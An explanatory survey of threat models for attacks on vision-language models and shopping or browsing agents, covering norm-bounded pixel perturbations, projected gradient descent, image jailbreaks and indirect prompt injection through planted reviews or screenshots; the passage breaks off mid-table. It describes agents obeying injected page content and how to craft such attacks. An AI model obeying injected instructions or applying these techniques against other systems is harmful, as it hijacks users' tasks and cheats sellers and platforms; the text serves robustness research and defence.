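# Attacker assumptions in robustness research on vision-language models and AI agents

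## What a threat model is, and what is being attacked

Robustness research on AI systems studies how they behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. Much of it now concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, and agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a browser, that they use to carry out a user's task in several steps. Before testing either, an experimenter has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. A threat model is a written statement of that attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and limits, against which people test or defend a system.

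Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count the threat model as part of the defence because it makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. An attacker who can rewrite a model's weights beats any defence against altered inputs, so a claim that a model is "robust" that does not specify the attacker is either trivially false or too vague for an experiment to contradict. Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing these rates across threat models, because activating a hidden trigger from the training data and spoiling a robot's performance with a visual patch are different risks.

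### The five parts

Researchers divide threat models into parts in different ways. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses knowledge, capabilities and goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes attack and defence as a game, which adds the question of who moves first. Combining the two, and separating what an attacker can produce from how far it may go, gives five parts: the attacker's goal, what it knows, what it can produce, how far it may go, and who moves first.

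**Goal.** An untargeted attacker accepts any error, such as a classifier labeling a cat photo as anything except a cat, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one. Attacks on agents are mostly targeted, since a seller, for example, gains nothing by merely confusing a shopping agent.

**Knowledge.** White-box attackers have the model's weights and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Black-box attackers can at most send inputs and see outputs. Attackers may also know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

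The **action space** is the set of inputs or changes the attacker is allowed to produce. It can be as narrow as undetectable edits to one given picture or as wide as any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker chooses the picture it alters or must work with whichever one it receives.

**Limits** define what the attacker cannot change and how much it can do. Some exist in the real world, as when a shop's software stops one customer from editing another's review. Experimenters set others, such as a cap on the number of queries. The best known of these is the norm-bounded perturbation, a change whose size, measured by a mathematical norm, may not exceed a fixed value called epsilon (ε). For images, ε is usually the largest permitted change to any one colour value. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research often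 assumes attackers can do more than they can in practice, for example by allowing them too many queries.

A threat model includes the order in which the attacker and defender act. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a model to recognise them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished defence and look for a way round it. Researchers call an attacker who does this adaptive. Gilmer and colleagues point to a series of published detectors that others then broke, and suggest that clearer rules in each paper might have avoided this cycle.

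### How a VLM reads an image

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, commonly from 0 to 255. A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text that it converts into lists of numbers, or vectors. A VLM must therefore convert the pixels into vectors too. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the whole process as encoding, reasoning and decoding: an image encoder produces vectors, the language model processes them together with the text, and the VLM outputs an answer.

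*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 processes an image. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and computes a vector for each patch. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then shrinks the 64-by-64 grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 "visual tokens", and a last step converts these to the width that the language model expects. Qwen3-VL uses a small neural network to compress each two-by-two block of image features into one token, according to its technical report (Qwen, 2025). In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, the image vectors then go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Most current models have a separate encoder, but *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues,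 2026) studies designs that drop it and feed the patches almost directly to the language model.

Every step of this pipeline is arithmetic, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each colour value in the picture to make a chosen answer more likely. The pipeline also puts the picture and the user's request into one sequence of vectors, with no guarantee that only the request will act as an instruction.

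### How an agent acts on a page

An agent runs a VLM or a text-only model in a loop. It observes the page, decides on an action, carries it out, and observes the resulting page. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop for a shopping agent. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}, where *x* is the user's task, each *o* is an observation such as a screenshot, and each *a* is an action already taken. The next action is a function of that history. The agent is vulnerable because strangers may have written parts of every *o* and, as Wang and colleagues note, it cannot reliably treat *x* as instruction and the observations as data.

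Agents differ in what they observe. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, distinguish two types. A computer-use agent sees only screenshots and clicks at coordinates. A browser-use agent also receives the page's elements or HTML, the code behind the page, and can pick a button from a numbered list. This difference affects what an attacker can show the model. A link's true destination is in the HTML but may not appear in a screenshot, so a computer-use agent may be unable to check it before clicking. An agent that reads the HTML, however, can also read text that the page hides from people.

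### Who is on the page

Five parties matter. The user sets the task. The developer builds the model or agent, writes its standing instructions and adds defences. The site owner runs the shop or forum. Contributors (sellers, reviewers, commenters and advertisers) add content to it. Outsiders control no part of the page, so they would have to break into the site, intercept the connection or lure the agent to a page of their own.

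An agent should trust these parties to different degrees. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the usual ranking, from most to least trusted, as developer, operator (the business that deploys the agent), user, and environment. According to Chu, most agents implicitly trust material from the environment far more than its rank warrants.

Studies of web agents usually assume that the attacker is someone who contributes content to a site. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) lists commenters, reviewers, forum users, third-party sellers and advertisers as possible attackers, and assumes that site operators and model providers play no part in the attack. *Mind the Web* (2025) adds the assumption that the attacker cannot observe the agent's reasoning or change the user's task. In *Untrusted Content Masking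 for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) separate trusted from untrusted content by whether the site owner can vouch for it. Reviews are therefore untrusted, as are listings that the owner imported from another company.

Nikolić and colleagues also defend the assumption that a site's owner is honest. They argue that a malicious site can do harm as soon as it loads, however well the agent is protected from bad instructions, and that half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with a reputation to lose. The assumption seems fair for a large shop, but it is weaker when an agent follows search results to a little-known site. For unknown pages, they rely on defences without guarantees.

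The victim may also be someone other than the user. Wang and colleagues describe a planted review that steers an agent towards one product. The user may still get an acceptable purchase, but a competing seller loses a sale and the platform's rankings become slightly less reliable.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model break its safety rules. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. This is called visual prompt injection when the instructions are conveyed by the appearance of a page or image. Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are easy to confuse because the same technique, and sometimes the same altered image, can be used for both.

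*Image Hijacks* (2023), for example, uses one general method to produce images that make a VLM output a fixed sentence, leak the contents of its context, or comply with requests it should refuse. For the last of these, the jailbreak, it treats unlimited changes to the image as the most relevant case, because a user who controls the whole input has nobody to hide the image from. The image's appearance may matter if a third party has to get it past an innocent user.

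*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) examines that switch for image generators. An attacker who types the prompts is the only person involved and needs no stealth, while one who uploads doctored image prompts for other people to download has to make them look harmless. The remedy also changes, because a refusal fully defends against a jailbreak but leaves the person who downloaded a doctored image without the ordinary picture they wanted.

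Resisting a jailbreak therefore requires a model to disobey its user, while resisting an injection requires it to keep obeying the user and disregard everyone else. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, an indirect injection leaves the task *x* unchanged and alters the environment around it, so there is still an honest task, and one can check whether the agent completed it. A jailbreak enters through *x* itself, so there is no honest task to protect.

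One application can face attacks from both third parties and its own users. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that summarises product reviews. A reviewer might plant instructions to promote one toaster or discredit another, and a user might coax the assistant into saying something that embarrasses the company. Each attack needs its own response, such as removing the planted review or suspending the user's account.

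### One product page, two attackers

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a well-reviewed kettle for under $40, and the agent opens the page of one that costs $90. The seller wants the sale anyway and can alter the product photo by shifting each colour value by up to 16 levels, so 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. Suppose instead that the user's budget is large enough for the kettle, and a rival who can only write a review wants to prevent the sale.

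| Part | Seller who alters the photo | Rival who writes a review |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent buys this kettle despite the price limit | The agent rejects this kettle and buys another |
| Knowledge | Weights of some openly available model; perhaps the page layout | What any customer can see; no weights needed |
| Action space | Altered versions of one product photo | Any text that fits in one review |
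| Limits | At most 16 levels per colour value; nothing else on the page changes | The shop's rules on reviews; photo, price, page code and other people's reviews stay as they are |
| Order of play | Uploads the photo after the developer has fixed the agent's defences | Posts after the defences are fixed, and can reword the review later |

The seller's column comes close to a published threat model. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker is an ordinary user of a shopping or classifieds site who can alter one image, with a perturbation limit (ε) of 16/256. The attack leaves unchanged about 95% of the pixels the agent sees, the goal the agent is given, its prompts and weights, and everyone else's listings. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) study a merchant with about half that limit, 8/255, but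 add an assumption. Their agent answers with screen coordinates, so the merchant must know where the product will appear to push the agent towards the right ones. They therefore give the merchant access to the screenshot or to a stable page template, and acknowledge that this makes the attacker stronger than a merchant who only uploads a picture.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tests an attacker with the rival's goal, a malicious reviewer who tries to stop an agent from buying a particular product. Wang and colleagues say that someone in that position cannot rewrite the page's structure, add buttons, open a pop-up or read the agent's internal state. They argue that benchmarks that allow these things exaggerate the danger to deployed agents. Zhang and colleagues allow a pop-up, through an advertising slot or an overlay, but rule out pixel-level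 changes. A defence that passes either test has therefore not been tested against the other's attacker, or against the seller with the doctored photo.

The seller can change how the model interprets the product while a shopper notices little or nothing. The photo probably appears in the search results too, so the agent may process it before opening the product page. But the seller cannot add legible text, such as a "best deal" banner, without breaking the 16-level limit. Calculating the changes also requires gradients from some model, which may not resemble the one inside the agent.

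An attacker who writes a review doesn't need to compute anything. Wang and colleagues note that a plainly worded malicious instruction in a review can be enough to take over an agent. A review can also carry information that a faint change to a photo could hardly convey, such as the name of another product or a reason to distrust the one being reviewed. However, shoppers and moderators can read the review, and a computer-use agent that never scrolls down to the reviews won't see it.

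A real merchant could change both a product's picture and its description. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) lets its attacker do both at once, but limits how much the image can change. A real seller could upload a different picture altogether, because shops don't normally measure how far a new photo departs from the old one. Researchers took the 16-level limit from earlier work on image classifiers.

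## Small changes to pixels: the norm-bounded attacker

The seller who alters the product photo is a norm-bounded attacker. A survey, *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), gives the general form of the problem that such an attacker tries to solve:

max L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), over all δ in Δ

The picture *x* is a list of numbers, one for each colour value, and δ is a list of changes of the same length. The model is *f* and the correct answer is *y*. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from *y*, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *y*. Δ is the attacker's action space. For a norm-bounded attacker, it contains every δ whose norm is at most ε (‖δ‖ ≤ ε). The changed picture must also be valid, with every colour value between 0 and 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini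 and Wagner, 2016) handles this condition separately as a "box constraint". A targeted attacker instead minimises the loss for the answer it wants.

A norm turns the whole list of changes into a single number. Suppose a tiny picture has four colour values and the attacker changes them by 3, −4, 0 and 0. The L-infinity norm (L∞) is the largest single change, here 4. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, here √(9 + 16) = 5. The L0 norm counts the values that changed, here 2. (Strictly, L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.)

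An L∞ limit caps how far each pixel value can change, but lets the attacker change all of them. An L0 limit caps how many values the attacker can change, but not how far each one moves. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in one place. Most pixel attacks on VLMs use L∞. Papers often scale colour values from 0–255 to 0–1, so they write a change of 16 levels as 16/255.

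### Searching for the worst change

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, measured in L2, that would make a classifier produce that label, instead of limiting the size of the change in advance. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an optimisation method that finds an approximate one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that the search was too slow to repeat inside a training run. Their fast gradient sign method replaces it with one step:

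*x* + ε · sign(∇L)

The fast gradient sign method takes the sign of each entry in the gradient of the loss, ∇L, and moves the corresponding colour value the full distance ε in that direction to raise the loss. Simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable to such changes, so the weakness is not peculiar to deep networks.

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recommended many small steps, a method known as projected gradient descent (PGD). Most pixel attacks on VLMs still build on it. It works as follows:

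1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point inside the permitted set.
2. Run the picture through the model and calculate the loss.
3. Work backwards through the model's arithmetic to get the gradient for every colour value.
4. Move each value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Bring any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and any value outside 0 to 255 back into range. This is the projection.
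6. Return to step 2, for tens or thousands of rounds.

With a limit of 16 levels and a step of one, a pixel value that starts at 120 and keeps rising reaches 136 after 16 rounds and stays there. A value that starts at 250 stops at 255, the maximum. Under an L2 limit, the projection instead scales down all the changes by the same factor until their L2 norm is ε.

This search may not find the worst change in the set. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the assumed attacker could achieve, and it can depend heavily on how long the search runs. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tried to make a VLM produce chosen captions by changing each colour value by at most one level. They succeeded on 12% of images after 100 rounds, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000.

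A weak search can also make a vulnerable model look safe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, first ran plain PGD on LLaVA, an open VLM, and could not make it output exact sentences. They blamed the abrupt clipping in the projection step, among other things, and replaced it with a smooth function whose output always stays within the permitted range. Carlini and Wagner had proposed a similar remedy for the box constraint nine years earlier. With the smooth function and a better optimiser, the attack succeeded in 83 to 100% of tests on LLaVA, depending on the user's prompt.

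### A picture 224 pixels square

A common input size for image encoders is 224 by 224 pixels, which at three colour values per pixel gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Under an L∞ limit of ε = 16/255, the attacker may change every value by up to 16 levels in either direction. Each value therefore has 33 permitted settings, or fewer if it starts less than 16 levels from 0 or 255. If every value has all 33, the attacker can choose from 33¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images, a number with about 228,600 digits.

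That is a tiny fraction of all possible pictures of this size, which number about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ according to *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023). It is still far more than the number of possible texts of the same token length. A picture of this size takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, and 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10¹²⁸ combinations.

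Tiny changes matter because they add up across the many values in an image. Suppose the loss gradient has a magnitude of 0.001 for each value, with colours on the 0-to-1 scale. Moving one value by 16/255 raises the loss by only about 0.00006. If the model is roughly linear over such short distances, moving all 150,528 values in the right directions raises the loss by about 9.4, which divides the probability of the correct answer by more than 12,000.

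Three possible changes to a plain picture illustrate what the limit rules out. The picture is a light square, 100 pixels wide and at level 220, in the middle of a dark background at level 20. Someone could add faint noise to the whole picture, shift it one pixel to the right, or paste a grey pop-up, 100 by 60 pixels and at level 120, onto the background.

| Change | Values changed (L0) | Largest change (L∞) | L2 size, in levels | Within 16/255? |
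|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that moves every value by 16 | 150,528 | 16 | 6,208 | Yes |
| Shift by one pixel | 600 | 200 | 4,899 | No |
| Pasted pop-up | 18,000 | 100 | 13,416 | No |

The shift alters only the columns at the square's left and right edges, where dark pixels become light and light ones dark. A person would hardly notice it, and it is smaller than the noise by both L0 and L2, but its L∞ size is more than twelve times the limit. A shift stays within the limit only if no two horizontal neighbours differ by more than 16 levels, as in a blank or very blurred picture. The pop-up would stay within it only if its colours nearly matched the pixels it covered.

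*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compares the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, with scaled, rotated and shifted copies. None of the copies fell within the usual norm limits. Yet Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that small rotations and shifts alone significantly lower a classifier's accuracy. Such changes can also happen by accident, for example when an object is off-centre.

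Researchers can define a different set of allowed changes for an attacker who controls one region of a picture. *Image Hijacks* tests an attacker who can change only a square patch, but can fill it with anything. When the patch stayed in one place, 60 by 60 pixels (7% of the picture) were enough to make the model output an exact sentence 95% of the time. When the patch's position varied at random, a similar result required 160 by 160 pixels, about half the picture. An attacker who can't predict the page layout therefore needs a much larger patch.

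### What a fixed set makes possible

Checking whether a change is permitted takes no judgement, because researchers only need to subtract one picture from the other and look at the largest difference. Two laboratories that use the same model, pictures and ε are working on the same problem, and others can add to their results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records the best accuracy of classifiers on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255. *Image Hijacks* reports that this figure rose from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023. Progress was slow, and researchers could measure it only because they used a common limit.

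A fixed set of allowed changes also makes it possible to prove that no attack within the set will succeed, which testing cannot do. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides such a proof, called a certificate, for models that take several kinds of input at once, such as a camera image and a depth image. The attacker may add, delete or modify up to *r*₁ elements of the first input, *r*₂ of the second and so on, where an element can be a pixel or a frame of audio. There is no limit on how much each element may change. The certificate guarantees the same prediction for every combination of inputs that the attacker could produce within those limits. Wang, Fu and colleagues chose this L0-like limit because counting elements makes sense for any type of input.

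The proof relies on a vote. The system draws many random samples of elements from the inputs, has an ordinary model label each sample, and returns the most common label. An attacker who has changed only a few elements cannot affect the samples that don't include those elements.

Suppose an attacker has altered 100 pixels in a single picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and each sample contains 100 pixels. About 82% of samples contain no altered pixel, so the attack can affect at most 18% of the votes. At worst, it moves 18 percentage points from the leading label to the runner-up, so any label that leads by more than about 36 points is safe. Adding a second input that the attacker can also alter reduces the share of untouched samples, so the lead has to be larger. The system estimates the vote shares from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

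Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on finding the road in driving scenes and on recognising emotions in video. In both tasks, the model picks labels from a fixed list. A chat VLM writes open-ended text, so it is unclear what counts as "the same prediction" when two differently worded answers can be equally good. Qi and colleagues describe this, along with the computation required, as a major barrier to using such defences on language models. The guarantee also covers only changes within the specified set. Shifting a detailed photo by one pixel alters nearly every pixel, far more than a certificate of this kind could allow.

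### When the output is text

A classifier gives one label, but a VLM produces a string of tokens, each depending on those before it. Schlarmann and Hein adapt the loss accordingly. If the attacker wants the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₘ and the text in the prompt is *q*, the loss is

−Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *q*, *x* + δ)

The formula sums the negative log-probability of each token in the chosen text, given the altered picture, the prompt and the earlier tokens of that text. A targeted attacker minimises this sum. An untargeted attacker replaces the chosen text with the correct caption and maximises the sum. The projection step is the same as for a classifier.

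They tried both attacks on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with nine billion parameters. The untargeted attack cut its captioning score from 84 to 9.6 with changes of one level and to 1.7 with changes of four. For comparison, correct captions randomly assigned to the wrong pictures score about 3. In the targeted attack, one-level changes made the model output a short request to reset a password on 52% of images. They produced a longer false statement about vaccination on only 4% of images, but four-level changes raised that to 84%.

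In these tests, each altered picture had to work with one known prompt. *Image Hijacks* sets a harder task by summing the loss over a large collection of instructions, so that one picture produces the chosen output whatever the user asks. Seeking a still broader effect, Qi and colleagues optimised a picture to make a small set of hateful sentences more likely, and found that it also made models comply with many other kinds of request they would normally refuse.

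The attacker can also leave the text out of the loss and target the image encoder. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) alter the picture so that the encoder's output vectors point in different directions from those for the original. This requires the encoder's weights but not the prompt, the correct answer or access to the language model. They prove that, under mild conditions, a change in the encoder's output must also change the language model's input if a single linear layer connects the two, as in the first LLaVA.

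An attack's effect depends on which vectors it targets. Encoders in the widely used CLIP family produce one vector that summarises the whole picture and one for each patch. Earlier attacks targeted the summary vector, but VLMs typically use the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues calculate that an attack on the summary vector disturbs the language model's input less than a fifth as much as an equally strong attack on the patch vectors. With limits of 2/255 and 4/255, their method reduced captioning performance by 94.5% and accuracy on questions about pictures by 75.7%.

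Pushing the vectors away from the original spoils the answer but does not determine what replaces it. An attacker can instead pull them towards those of another picture, so that the model describes the wrong scene. Conveying an instruction this way is harder. *Image Hijacks* reports an informal attempt to match a picture's vectors to those of a written prompt, which did not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. The paper's method had to adjust the picture based on the model's output instead.

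Pixel attacks drew interest in 2023 partly because they worked so easily. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested existing text attacks that could insert 30 freely chosen tokens into a conversation with Vicuna, a chatbot. The best got it to produce a toxic phrase 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases with known solutions on a smaller model. The better attack found a solution in only 11% of cases. The image attack succeeded every time on all the VLMs they tried. Text attacks improved within months. In *Image Hijacks*, a newer text attack jailbroke LLaVA 82% of the time, though it could force an exact sentence in only 13.5% of attempts.

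### A simulated shop in 2026

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested the norm-bounded seller in a working but artificial online shop. An agent received an order such as "buy a sweater", looked at screenshots of the storefront and chose what to click. The seller perturbed one product photo by at most 16/255. The agent ran on either LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL, both small open models with about seven billion parameters. Each combination of model and attack had 630 trials.

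Two of the attacks, PGD and the basic iterative method, used the agent's own weights. They differ only in that PGD starts from a random point and the basic iterative method starts from the unaltered photo. The third attack used four CLIP encoders as stand-ins and pushed the photo's vectors away from those of the original. On LLaVA-1.5, the reported success rates were 52.6% for the basic iterative method, 53.8% for PGD and 66.9% for the CLIP attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, they were only 6.5%, 7.7% and 15.5%, in the same order.

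The paper defines success as the agent buying the wrong product that the attacker had targeted. The figures measure something looser. Each is exactly 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so it includes every other wrong purchase and the mistakes that the agents made without any attack. In one of the paper's own examples, an agent told to buy trousers bought a golf bag, although the altered photo showed a sweatshirt. Subtracting the errors made without an attack gives a fairer estimate of the damage:

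| Attack | LLaVA-1.5: purchases that went wrong | Increase over no attack | Qwen2.5-VL: purchases that went wrong | Increase over no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | – | 1.7% | – |
| Basic iterative method | 52.6% | 42.8 points | 6.5% | 4.8 points |
| PGD | 53.8% | 44.0 points | 7.7% | 6.0 points |
| CLIP stand-ins | 66.9% | 57.1 points | 15.5% | 13.8 points |

The gap between the models remains after this correction. The table cannot show how often a seller would have made a sale, which is presumably what a seller cares about. The CLIP attack's loss does not include a target product.

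Surprisingly, the attack without access to the agent's weights did best. All three attacks had the same limit of 16/255, so an attacker with the weights could have used the photo that the CLIP attack produced. The two lower rates must therefore understate what that limit allows, and the highest may too. Two of the four stand-ins also have the same design as LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, so they were more similar to the target than the attack's lack of access to the weights suggests.

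Paredes La Torre attributes the gap to differences in architecture but does not say which. Size probably does not explain it, since the two models are about equally large. Earlier work described in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also found that neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution made open VLMs more robust to PGD. The result does not show that the Qwen family resists pixel attacks in general, since Wang and colleagues jailbroke the previous version, Qwen2-VL, in 99% of attempts with changes of only four levels. However, their attacker controlled the whole image, while the seller's photo filled only part of a screenshot.

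### How the usual limit grew

In the summer of 2023, Schlarmann and Hein kept ε at 1/255 or 4/255 because their attacker was a third party who had to get a doctored picture past an honest user. Qi and colleagues used 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 that summer, and also ran attacks with no limit. They were studying jailbreaks, which need no stealth. They also wanted one picture to work with many different requests, and Schlarmann and Hein attribute the larger values to this. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know the worst a model could do and saw no inherent reason to keep the change small, so they set ε "arbitrarily large" and measured the distortion only afterwards.

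More ambitious goals also require larger perturbation bounds. In *Image Hijacks*, the success rate for forcing an exact sentence rose from 0% at 2/255 to 94% at 4/255. Getting the model to answer as if a false fact were true, including on related questions, worked 5% of the time at 8/255, 10% at 16/255 and 40% at 32/255.

Raising the limit on pixel changes doesn't always raise the measured success rate. The jailbreak in the same study succeeded 92% of the time at 16/255 but only 64% with no limit. Every picture allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one, so a perfect attacker would never do worse with the larger limit. The study's suggested explanation is that, with more freedom, the search became too good at reproducing its training examples and stopped producing real answers.

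Limits have also grown because attacks built on one model for use against another typically need larger changes, as Mei and colleagues note. The growth has not been uniform, since they kept to 2/255 and 4/255, but the middle of the range has risen. Wang and colleagues tested 4, 8 and 16/255 in 2025. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, ran some of their experiments at 32/255 and called 8/255 a "tighter" budget, though it is eight times the smallest limit of 2023.

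More robust models do not seem to be the cause, at least where the attacker has the weights. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes from 4/255 to 16/255, their jailbreak rates on four open VLMs rose by at most about 2 percentage points on one set of requests and 7.5 on another. The attack already achieved most of its success at 4/255.

Papers still describe these changes as hard to see, although the changes they allow have grown larger. Schlarmann and Hein called changes of one and four levels "hardly visible", especially the smaller ones. Paredes La Torre justifies changes of 16 levels by citing "standard imperceptibility conventions". The same thing happened earlier in research on classifiers, where Gilmer and colleagues had observed by 2018 that the perturbations in recent papers were usually large enough for people to see.

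## Whether an attack has to be invisible

The usual reason for limiting attacks to small pixel changes is that a person might notice larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues found this limit in well over fifty papers on defences and asked whether any real attacker has to stay within it. They sorted attackers by what they may submit, from the most restricted to the least restricted.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
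|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that nobody can tell it from the original | A stop sign with alterations too small to see (a common example, but not a realistic one) |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
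| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to a person like a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | A spam image that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever a thief holds up to a stolen phone to unlock it by face recognition |

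How well an attack must be hidden depends on who sees the altered input and whether they can compare it with the original. Viewers of a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with obvious cropping. A guard might stop a disguised visitor, but has never seen the visitor's undisguised face, so the disguise only has to look like a real person. An indistinguishability requirement is much stricter, because it compares the altered input with its original. A shopper looking at an altered product photo can't make that comparison either, since the shop does not show the original next to it.

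### The stop sign and other cruder attacks

Gilmer and colleagues had plausible examples for every action space except the narrowest, in which the attacker must make an indistinguishable change. For that one, they "were unable to find a compelling example". Subtlety can help, since an attack that few people notice is easier to deny and lasts longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can still try a visible one, or start from a different picture.

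Their best-known argument concerns the stop sign, perhaps the most common example in the papers they criticise. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could use time and expertise to make a subtle alteration to the sign, which may not work on the car's actual software. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and always defeats the classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

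Other popular examples have similar problems. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a speed camera misreads it, but a wrongly ticketed person can contest the fine, and then a human looks at the photo. A spray that overexposes the photo makes the plate unreadable to the human as well. If someone tricks a cash machine into reading a larger sum on a cheque, the bank has a reason to reverse the payment as soon as a teller compares the cheque with the sum the machine read.

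These examples are mostly physical, and a cruder attack may not exist online. An online seller cannot knock over a rival's listing.

### Four premises

The case for studying an attacker who makes only small changes rests on four premises:

1. The attacker starts from a given picture.
2. A person inspects the altered picture, and the attack fails if that person notices something.
3. A change with a small norm goes unnoticed.
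4. No easier attack would do the job.

Most attackers choose their own picture. A seller, for example, picks the angle, lighting and background, and can retake the photo if the first one does not work. Gilmer and colleagues describe an extreme version, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photo shows a hot dog, did this for fun and posted results that included a dachshund in a hot dog costume. A defence that makes a model more resistant to small changes but less accurate on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier.

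An attacker sometimes needs an image of a particular subject, such as a photo of the moon landing to cast doubt on it. The attacker can still choose among many photos and crop them, so "content-preserving" describes the restriction better than "indistinguishable".

The premise that a person inspects the result is weakest for agents that run unsupervised. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle and goes to lunch, nobody sees the product photo before the purchase. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes such a case in Fellou, an AI browser. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible text on a page as trustworthy. For the attack to work, the user only had to ask Fellou to open the attacker's site. Hiding the text would not have helped the attacker and might have weakened the attack.

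Even if the agent's user never sees a manipulated product photo, shoppers, rivals and moderators may see it in the listing, some of them days later. The seller therefore needs the photo to stay up long enough to earn back the cost of the attack, which is a looser requirement than fooling an alert observer at the moment of attack. An attacker who lures an agent to a site that nobody else visits does not have to meet even this looser requirement.

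### How small is unnoticeable

The premise about norms can be tested experimentally. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people, who each judged whether 50 bird photos had been altered. They did poorly when each colour value could change by at most one or two levels. At four levels they caught the alteration more than half the time, and at eight, over 80% of the time. The conditions favoured detection, because the participants had seen examples, knew what to look for, and saw four altered photos for every clean one. A shopper scrolling through search results would surely catch fewer. *Hide and Seek* (2022) found that people also miss more alterations when they have no original for comparison, and shoppers normally don't have one.

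Unfortunately for the attacker, the changes that people miss are also the ones that work least well on recent models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) builds altered pictures on openly available image encoders and then tries them on commercial VLMs. Its strongest attack had these success rates:

| Limit | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
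|---|---|---|---|---|---|
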